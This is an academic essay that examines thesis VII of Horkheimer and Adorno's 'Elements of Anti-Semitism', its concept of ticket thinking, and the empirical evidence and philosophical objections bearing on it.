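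All of this helps explain how many people could take part in the killing or accept it without deciding about any individual victim, but not why anyone wanted the victims dead.

### The loss of experience

When the masses accept the reactionary ticket, their own experiences of Jews play no part. Horkheimer and Adorno say that anti-Semitism is as likely to take hold in areas the Nazis called "Jew-free" as in Hollywood. They use "experience" to mean what someone learns from dealing with particular things and people and can use to correct a concept. They write that cliché has replaced such experience, and that diligent acceptance has replaced the imagination it requires.

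In "Experience and Poverty" (1933), the critic Walter Benjamin had already described experience as something that could be lost. He begins with a story from school readers. A dying man tells his sons that treasure is buried in his vineyard. They dig and find nothing, but in the autumn their vines bear more than any others in the region, and they realize their father has passed on the experience that happiness lies in work and not in gold. In the next passage, published in English as *How WWI Changed the Meaning of 'Barbaric'*, Benjamin asks who can still tell a proper story or has a helpful proverb ready. Soldiers came home from the First World War silent, and poorer in experiences they could impart.

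Graf regards anti-Semitism as a symptom of lost experience and quotes Benjamin's essay at length. Benjamin writes that trench warfare, inflation, hunger and the conduct of those in power had contradicted everything people thought they knew. He describes people who had gone to school in horse-drawn trams standing in a landscape where only the clouds were still the same.

Thesis VII does not mention Benjamin, and it describes a different loss. Benjamin's soldiers had lived through more than they could put into words or understand with what their elders had taught them, whereas ticket thinkers have an explanation before anything has happened to them. In both cases, people can no longer turn what happens to them into knowledge to guide their next judgment.

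Experience also takes time. Horkheimer and Adorno write that since Hamlet, modern people had seen hesitation as a sign of reflection and humanity. They liken the time "wasted" in hesitating to trade, which stands between production and consumption. Now individuals receive their tickets from the powers that be, as customers receive cars from a factory's own sales outlets. The comparison recalls thesis III, where the Jewish merchant takes the blame for the whole economy. A centralized economy tries to do without intermediaries, including both the merchant and the hesitating individual.

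### The individual as a small business

Horkheimer and Adorno explain these losses economically. Following the theory of state capitalism, they assume that large organizations have displaced the free market. The old specialist shop had its own initiative and organization, but it was complicated, expensive and risky to run, so competition replaced it with the department store. Horkheimer and Adorno argue that the same is happening to the individual, whom they call a "psychological small business".

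This business developed with the market economy. Workers had to find employment for themselves and adapt to new techniques, and entrepreneurs had to calculate their own advantage. Both needed the inner apparatus for making decisions that Freud described. In his account, the id presses for satisfaction, the superego forbids it, and the ego mediates between them and keeps the drives within the limits of self-preservation. Horkheimer and Adorno call neuroses the incidental expenses of this business. Despite these neuroses, it allowed people to deal with one another relatively freely. Milbradt stresses that Horkheimer and Adorno do not idealize the period. The market freed many people from tutelage, but it also forced them to succeed economically to support themselves and their families.

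Large combines no longer need millions of separate decision-makers. A hierarchy that extends from trade associations to the national administration decides for people at work, and mass culture decides for them in private life. In the words of thesis VII, "committees and stars function as ego and superego". People who stop thinking for themselves and adapt are therefore behaving sensibly from their own point of view, since independent judgment brings them trouble and changes nothing. Horkheimer and Adorno say that the irrationality of such adaptation has become "more reasonable than reason" for the individual.

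Thesis VII does not explain in detail how a change in the size of companies affects a child's inner life. Borzuk fills this gap with a later text on the family by Horkheimer and Adorno. A father who has lost his economic independence also loses authority at home, so his children can no longer fully identify with him and make his demands their own. Harsh as it was, this process was how children had once become independent. In Germany, according to this text, the absence of such authority created a longing for a substitute, from which Hitler benefited.

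Adorno states the connection between economy and thought more briefly in *The Authoritarian Personality*. In a passage quoted by Milbradt, he says that ticket thinking is possible only because "standardized, opaque, and overpowering social processes" largely determine the lives of those who engage in it. People whose lives are standardized in this way also take on standardized opinions.

Horkheimer and Adorno extend the idea to world politics. A few armed blocs divide the world, and people choose the communist or the fascist ticket according to whether the Red Army or the laboratories of the West impress them more. The blocs' power rests entirely on the passivity of the masses, who nevertheless see that power as a fixed reality. By voting for a ticket, people adapt to this illusion and help to sustain it. Anyone who sees through it seems to be hallucinating, and others shun the reluctant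 voter as a deserter.

### How the ticket supplies an enemy

Horkheimer and Adorno argue that hatred of Jews can persist even though individuals have become redundant, because only the capacity to decide has withered. The drives remain, and the ticket, which they compare to a gearwheel, engages with everything in the old psychology that was compulsive, unfree and irrational.

The reactionary ticket suits people who are both conventional and destructive. Their tendency to persecute comes before any reaction to Jews, and the ticket then provides "an adequate object". Thesis VII connects this to the elements of anti-Semitism in the earlier theses, which once came from experience and lost their force when experience declined. The ticket now revives them, although its supporters may have no dealings with Jews. The Jewish middleman became the complete image of the devil only when he no longer existed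 as an economic figure.

Anti-Semites hardly need enthusiasm any more. Horkheimer and Adorno describe an anti-Semitic family man who watches events as if they were an irresistible historical trend, and takes part only when his job with the Party or in a Zyklon gas factory requires it. Milbradt compares him with the "manipulative" type in *The Authoritarian Personality*, who treats people as objects to handle and thinks of gas chambers rather than pogroms. Adorno writes that people of this type "do not even have to hate the Jews" because they deal with them by administrative measures. But he adds that the Jews' supposed individualism provokes this type, so even here the choice of victim is not entirely arbitrary.

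### Why a better ticket is not enough

Since anti-Semitism is only one item on a list, the obvious remedy is to remove it or to persuade people to choose another list. The final pages of thesis VII explain why Horkheimer and Adorno think this would fail. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Anti-Semitism now exists only as one item on a ticket, and leaders could exchange that item for another.
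2. Whatever is on the ticket, those who accept it whole gradually lose the ability to experience particular people and things.
3. People who have had to suppress their own nature and have lost this ability respond to difference with rage.
4. Therefore the rage would survive the removal of the anti-Semitic item, and it also threatens to take hold of people who choose the progressive ticket.

Horkheimer and Adorno conclude that "the ticket mentality itself" is anti-Semitic. This follows only if "anti-Semitic" is used more broadly than usual, to cover hostility to any difference. Otherwise, supporters of a progressive party would have to be enemies of the Jews, although nothing on their ticket mentions Jews. The third premise, rage at difference, matters most because without it, people who cannot perceive differences might simply be indifferent to them. Horkheimer and Adorno rely on thesis V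 to explain this rage, which they call the rancor of people who are themselves subject to the domination of nature.

Horkheimer and Adorno do see a difference between the tickets. The progressive one attracts more humane people because it promises freedom. But that promise has little to do with the power structures that progressive decisions lead to. A party organization can have freedom in its program without becoming any freer itself, just as a chemical cartel can produce poison gas without hatred of Jews. Horkheimer and Adorno also write that the Jewish masses, though victims of anti-Semitism, are no more immune to ticket thinking than the most hostile youth organization.

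They also suggest how progressive anger might turn on the wrong people. At first it threatens what they call the "social minority", the people who control society. But property, control and management are so entangled that nobody can say exactly who belongs to this elite. The "natural minority" is easier to identify, so the anger can turn on it at any time. Milbradt warns against taking "natural" as a racial term, since Horkheimer and Adorno call race an ideology in the same passage. Following the literary scholar Jan Plug, he takes the word to refer to the image of the Jews as people who still have what society has forbidden everyone else.

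### Enlightenment mastering itself

Horkheimer and Adorno also find in the first premise "irrefutable reason to hope" that anti-Semitism will end. If the leaders could drop it as easily as a company moves its workers to another plant, nothing in the nature of society requires it. They immediately withdraw much of this hope, because the same process makes both anti-Semitism and freedom replaceable.

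Horkheimer and Adorno find another reason for hope in the fascist ticket, which is so empty that those it deceives must struggle desperately to keep believing in it. The lie is so enormous that people could find the truth in its opposite, and they can avoid seeing it only if they stop thinking altogether. Cohn infers that Horkheimer and Adorno consider this impossible, and that the delusion therefore has limits too.

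The thesis ends with the claim that enlightenment could break through its own limits if it mastered itself and assumed its own power. Cohn sees this as consistent with the rest of the chapter, because nothing outside reason could take reason beyond its limits. In the Portuguese translation he uses, enlightenment turns into violence here; the German word, *Gewalt*, can mean either power or violence. Cohn thinks it could refer to revolutionary force, or to the subtler force with which a thought breaks out of what seemed fixed. He also takes it, in practical terms, to mean setting human limits on the giant companies. Only people who are masters of themselves could set such limits, and thesis VII describes an economy that no longer produces such people.

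## Do the evidence and the objections leave the argument standing?

Thesis VII cites no surveys and hardly any documents, but the Institute for Social Research was collecting evidence on anti-Semitism in the same years. One of its studies dealt with American workers during the war, and another became *The Authoritarian Personality*. Readers can check some of what Horkheimer and Adorno assumed against these studies and later historical research.

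### American workers in wartime

The Institute studied anti-Semitism among American workers in 1944 and 1945, with support from the Jewish Labor Committee. The study was Neumann's idea. Horkheimer thought it "scientifically ridiculous" to survey the whole labor movement just to find some anti-Semitic reactions, and he told Neumann in 1942 that labor was not a hotbed of anti-Semitism.

Interviewers spoke to union members and unorganized workers in New York, Los Angeles, Detroit and Philadelphia to find out what they thought of Jews' supposed character traits, business practices and political influence. One account gives a sample of 566 workers, while a review of Worrell's *Dialectic of Solidarity*, a book about the study, gives more than 900 interviews.

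The study classified 30.7 percent of the workers as anti-Semitic. It put 10.6 percent in an "exterminatory" group, and another 10.2 percent hated Jews intensely without openly calling for their extermination. Workers with only a grammar school education were almost three times as likely to approve of the Nazi program as those with more education. Only 3.5 percent of workers aged 25 or younger condoned Nazi terror. Wages and skill made little difference.

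Neither major American party called for persecuting Jews in its program, so these workers had not picked up their hatred from a party's list. They could still have taken it ready-made from elsewhere, such as from radio agitators. But Arkadij Gurland, who wrote a large part of the report, found a source in their daily lives. Workers sold their labor at a union-negotiated rate that they could not change. In stores, they had no union to bargain for them, and prices varied in ways they did not understand. They usually thought of the storekeeper as a Jew, and concluded that Jews were cheating them out of their wages. Yet they encouraged the under-the-counter dealing they complained about, because they hoped to do better that way.

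Gurland's explanation is close to thesis III, in which the merchant takes the blame for exploitation in the factory. It is harder to reconcile with thesis VII, where the Jewish middleman has disappeared from the economy and experience no longer matters. These workers had dealt with Jewish shopkeepers and misunderstood the experience. But dealing with a grocer in Detroit could not have taught them everything they believed. Some were convinced that Jews had been a menace to the whole of German society, although they thought Jewish power in America was limited.

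The Institute never published the report. Clavey (2023) writes in *The Stereotype Takes Care of Everything* that the researchers at first saw anti-Semitism as an ideology that people could be argued out of, but came to see it as an irrational pathology. Clavey traces this change partly to the concept of the stereotype, which then became central to both *Dialectic of Enlightenment* and *The Authoritarian Personality*. If this is right, the labor study helped shape the Institute's theory, so it cannot serve as an independent test of that theory.

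### Measuring the potential fascist

*The Authoritarian Personality* was a much larger study. Its Berkeley-based research team gave questionnaires to 2,099 people, most of them in the San Francisco Bay Area (Gordon 2016, *The Authoritarian Personality Revisited*). Three scales measured anti-Semitism, hostility to outsiders in general, and political and economic conservatism. A fourth, the F scale, was supposed to measure a person's potential for fascism without mentioning Jews or politics. It covered nine traits, including submission to authority, a preoccupation with toughness and a tendency to think in rigid categories.

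In November 1944 Adorno wrote to Horkheimer that he had distilled a number of questions for the study from "Elements of Anti-Semitism" by "a kind of translation". This made some of the chapter's speculations testable, but it also meant that Adorno was looking for traits he already believed in.

In *The Authoritarian Personality, 50 Years Later*, the sociologist Martin calls *The Authoritarian Personality* "probably the most deeply flawed work of prominence in political psychology". Critics had long pointed to technical errors such as response set, the habit of answering in the same way whatever the question. But Martin thinks the more basic fault was that the researchers set out to prove the existence of a type of person whom they considered dangerous and had no sympathy for. Response set is an unusual problem in studying ticket thinking, because people who agree with every statement distort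 the results but also show roughly the fault described in thesis VII.

The research team acknowledged other limits. Their sample did not represent the population, so they could not say how common prejudice was. They studied people's readiness to act rather than their actions, and they left historical and economic causes aside.

One result in *The Authoritarian Personality* counts against thesis VII. The researchers soon dropped the conservatism scale because it did not correlate strongly enough with anti-Semitism or hostility to outsiders. According to thesis VII, people who support breaking the unions also accept the persecution of the Jews that comes with it. In this sample, economic conservatism was a poor guide to what someone thought of Jews. Horkheimer and Adorno could reply that no party was offering Americans that combination, but then the sample cannot support their claim either.

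The research team assumed that a person's opinions form a pattern because they express "deep-lying trends in his personality". In thesis VII, the reason is that he has adopted a list somebody else put together. Both explanations predict that certain opinions will occur together, so a single questionnaire could not distinguish between them, even if it had found higher correlations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow people whose party changes its position on some question and see whether they change theirs.

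Adorno came closer to the thesis in his chapter on the political parts of the interviews. He discussed ticket thinking there under the "formal constituents" of political thinking, after ignorance and before specific topics such as unions and Russia. He paired it with personalization, the habit of seeing politics as the work of individual leaders. This was the right place to look, because ticket thinking concerns how people arrive at a view, not which view they hold. Interview passages can illustrate such thinking, but they cannot show that it had replaced every other kind.

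### Adorno's unpublished disagreement

If the individual is disappearing, as thesis VII claims, it is odd to look for an authoritarian personality. Adorno saw the difficulty. In 1948 he wrote "Remarks on *The Authoritarian Personality*", which he hoped to include in the book, but his colleagues left it out. Gordon reports that Adorno described high scorers on the F scale as "submissive centers of reactions" who look for the conventional thing to do. Adorno suggested that the psychology of the contemporary anti-Semite "presupposes the end of psychology itself".

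Gordon therefore finds two arguments in the project: the published one, that there is an authoritarian type of person, and Adorno's own more radical one, that authoritarian thinking is a general feature of modern society. Gordon applies the second to Donald Trump's supporters. A 2016 poll of 1,800 registered voters, which used four questions about raising children, had found that authoritarianism predicted support for Trump better than income or education did. Gordon objects that such findings let critics feel safely different from the people they describe. Adorno thought that people who scored low in the original project also had some fascist potential, insofar as they too thought in standard patterns.

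This agrees with thesis VII on progressive tickets. It also answers the sociologist Edward Shils, who accused the research team of overlooking authoritarians on the left. But it makes Adorno's theory very hard to refute, because almost any answer can count as support for it, whether the answer is prejudiced or unprejudiced in a conventional way. Adorno did include a "genuine liberal" among his types, so he thought that exceptions existed, but he didn't estimate how many.

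### Hatred without Jews

Horkheimer and Adorno's claim that people can hate Jews without knowing any has better support. When the plague reached Germany in the mid-fourteenth century, people in many towns accused the Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them, while people in other towns did not. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) examined whether this difference still mattered 600 years later. They collected data on almost 400 towns where Jews had lived both in the Middle Ages and between the world wars, and based their main results on 325 of them.

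In towns with a pogrom in 1348–50, attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times more likely than in towns without one. The Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was 1.5 times as high. Residents wrote more letters to the anti-Semitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, attacks on synagogues in 1938 were more common, and the regime deported a higher proportion of Jewish residents. Economic, geographical and institutional differences between the towns did not explain the connection.

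All these towns had Jewish residents when the later violence began, so the data provide no direct evidence about places without Jews. But hostile attitudes apparently survived in areas where Jews had been largely absent for centuries. Voigtländer and Voth think that passion plays, sculptures on churches and local festivals may have helped preserve these attitudes. People in the Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a pogrom of 1337 every year until 1968. England remained hostile to Jews between their expulsion in 1290 and their return in 1656, and Spanish children until recently played a game called "Killing Jews" around Easter.

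These examples support the premise but weaken thesis VII's use of it. An Englishman in 1500 had no dealings with Jews and took his opinion of them from others. Hatred of Jews without experience of them is therefore much older than the economy that is supposed to have caused it. Horkheimer and Adorno partly concede this when they say that anti-Semitic views had always been stereotyped. Their claim about their own time would then have to rest on the other half of the argument, that people had stopped deciding whether to hold such views.

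The old pattern was weaker in cities with a tradition of long-distance trade, such as the members of the Hanseatic League, and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. The first result may fit Horkheimer and Adorno's comparison of reflection with trade, since people who regularly deal with strangers have a chance to correct what their parents told them. But traders may also simply have had a financial reason not to hate their customers. The second result does not fit the thesis, because growth and migration, two of the main effects of industrialization, seem to have weakened the inherited hatred in these cities.

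### Was it still a motive of its own?

If anti-Semitism had become just one item on a party's ticket, people would have adopted it through their support for the party. But in 1928, existing hatred of Jews seems to have made some voters more likely to choose the Nazi Party. Its campaign still had a strong anti-Jewish focus, and the party did better where townspeople had murdered Jews in the fourteenth century.

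But the party received only 2.6 percent of the national vote in 1928. If it won 2.6 percent in a town without a medieval pogrom, it would have won about 3.9 percent in an otherwise similar town with one. The party gained mass support only in the Depression, and thesis VII is about the masses. We may learn something from the 1928 figures about the last of the old anti-Semites, but little about the millions who later joined them.

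The later figures are more damaging. By 1938 all Germans lived under the same regime and the same official program, yet attacks on synagogues were still more common in towns that had seen a medieval pogrom. Something local must have affected how eagerly people took part. Thesis VII partly allows for this, since the ticket is supposed to engage impulses people already have. But if those impulses differ from town to town according to local history, the old hatred was still influencing how people acted.

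In 1996 the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen went much further, arguing that a deep-rooted German anti-Semitism was ultimately responsible for the Holocaust. He agrees with thesis VII that people can be anti-Semitic without contact with Jews, and he regards hatred in places without Jews as the best evidence that anti-Semitism has nothing to do with what Jews do. But he takes the opposite position on motive, holding that the perpetrators hated Jews out of conviction. Voigtländer and Voth call his claims controversial and mention historians who give more weight to economic plans or to the war in the East. Their own results do not prove him right, because they show differences between German towns, and a factor that made some towns more violent than others need not explain why the state decided to murder all Jews.

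Adorno had rejected any such direct line, writing in the "Remarks" (quoted in Werz 1998, *Personality, Authority, and Society*) that one cannot construct an immediate connection between the religious curse on the Jews and the administrative planning of their liquidation. He can be right about the planning even if the old hatred helped to determine who threw the stones. The Institute's *Research Project on Anti-Semitism*, a plan for its studies, had been more cautious than thesis VII. It described hatred of Jews as never vanquished and able to flare up at any moment.

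Horkheimer and Adorno claim that earlier anti-Semites made up their own minds and later ones did not. This historical claim needs evidence from both periods, but they offer little more than a few agitators for the first and their general theory of the economy for the second. Brumlik is therefore right to complain here about the missing historical sources. He adds that Horkheimer and Adorno were unfamiliar with the various forms of Jew-hatred in antiquity and the Middle Ages. König replies that Brumlik leaves it unclear what merit the chapter would then have. It could be the analysis of judgment, which does not depend on the claim about the two periods.

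### Why the Jews?

Thesis VII suggests that leaders could replace the Jews with another enemy if it suited them. The historian Moishe Postone gave a reason to doubt this in a 1980 essay on anti-Semitism and National Socialism. He argued that modern anti-Semites credit Jews with an immense, intangible and international power, rather than simply looking down on them as they might on another minority. Postone explains this belief by the way capitalism appears to people. Its concrete side, such as machines and manual work, looks natural and healthy, while its abstract side, such as money and finance, looks like an alien force. Anti-Semites identify the Jews with that force, so they believe they are rebelling against domination when they attack Jews.

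If he is right, another minority could take over the role only if it took on this image of hidden power. The American workers partly fit his account. Nearly 80 percent of the anti-Semites among them complained that Jews were mercenary, but few thought that Jews ruled the world. The German data cannot test his claim, because Voigtländer and Voth say they cannot distinguish anti-Semitism from a hatred of minorities in general. Jews were the largest minority in Germany in both periods.

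Horkheimer and Adorno can answer that they explain the image of the Jews elsewhere. In thesis III they derive it from trade and finance, much as Postone does, and in thesis VII they say that the ticket revives such older elements. Leaders could then transfer the rage to another target, but they could not invent a new picture of the enemy overnight, because that picture has a history. This is a good reply, but it weakens the hope in thesis VII, which rests on the idea that the leaders could simply drop anti-Semitism. If capitalism keeps producing the image, as Postone believes, people can go on hating Jews after the leaders have lost interest.

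### Does conformity have to be hostile?

People can also accept a whole list of opinions without becoming hostile to anybody, because such a list need not include hostility. Someone who votes for everything a tolerant party proposes, without thinking about any of it, may live peacefully beside minorities for a lifetime.

*The Authoritarian Personality* itself gives a reason to separate the two. It concludes that appeals to reason or sympathy will probably fail with highly prejudiced people, and that closer contact with minorities will hardly influence people who are unable "to have experience". But appeals to their conventionality or respect for authority might work, and laws against discrimination would probably impress them. The same conformity that makes people dangerous under one government could therefore lead them to respect the rights of minorities under another.

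The conclusions add that such measures would not reduce anyone's potential for fascism, and this suggests the best reply to the objection. Ticket thinkers who behave tolerantly do so because tolerance is on the ticket. If hostility replaces it, nothing they have learned from their own dealings with people will make them hesitate. On this reading, ticket thinking removes one of the obstacles to hostility rather than creating it. This claim is plausible and serious, but it is weaker than the claim that the ticket mentality itself is anti-Semitic, which also depends on the unproven rage at difference.

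### Can the critics of reason trust their own?

Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who had been Adorno's assistant, raised a more general objection in several texts of the 1980s. He argued that Horkheimer and Adorno criticize reason so completely that they call into question the possibility of their own rational criticism. If enlightened thinking serves domination from beginning to end, readers have no reason to believe a book that is itself an example of it. The literary scholar Jan Philipp Reemtsma noticed a related paradox. Horkheimer and Adorno accuse philosophers of cutting away whatever does not fit their systems, but they themselves assign every phenomenon its place and leave no room for chance.

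Reemtsma's point applies well to thesis VII, in which department stores, summary trials, car sales and neuroses all illustrate the same development and none is given a cause of its own.

König accepts both objections. He thinks a critique of reason by means of reason inevitably leads to contradictions that nobody can resolve. But he does not consider the book refuted. He writes that expressing their horror was far more important to Horkheimer and Adorno than accounting for the position from which they expressed it. He finds it more troubling that they never got beyond the contradiction in their later work, though he connects even this to their lasting fear after the Nazis had threatened them with extermination.

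This explains why Horkheimer and Adorno wrote as they did, but not why anyone should believe them. Thesis VII contains a better defense. It distinguishes people who let a particular case change their concepts from people who do not, rather than rejecting judgment as such. Horkheimer and Adorno can therefore claim to belong to the first group without contradicting themselves. They cannot mean literally that only ticket thinking is left, since noticing it requires some other kind of thinking. They also have to apply the same test to their own concepts. Although they expect experience to wither everywhere in modern society, they should be able to learn from the young American workers who rejected Nazi terror and from the growing German cities where a 600-year-old hatred had begun to fade.
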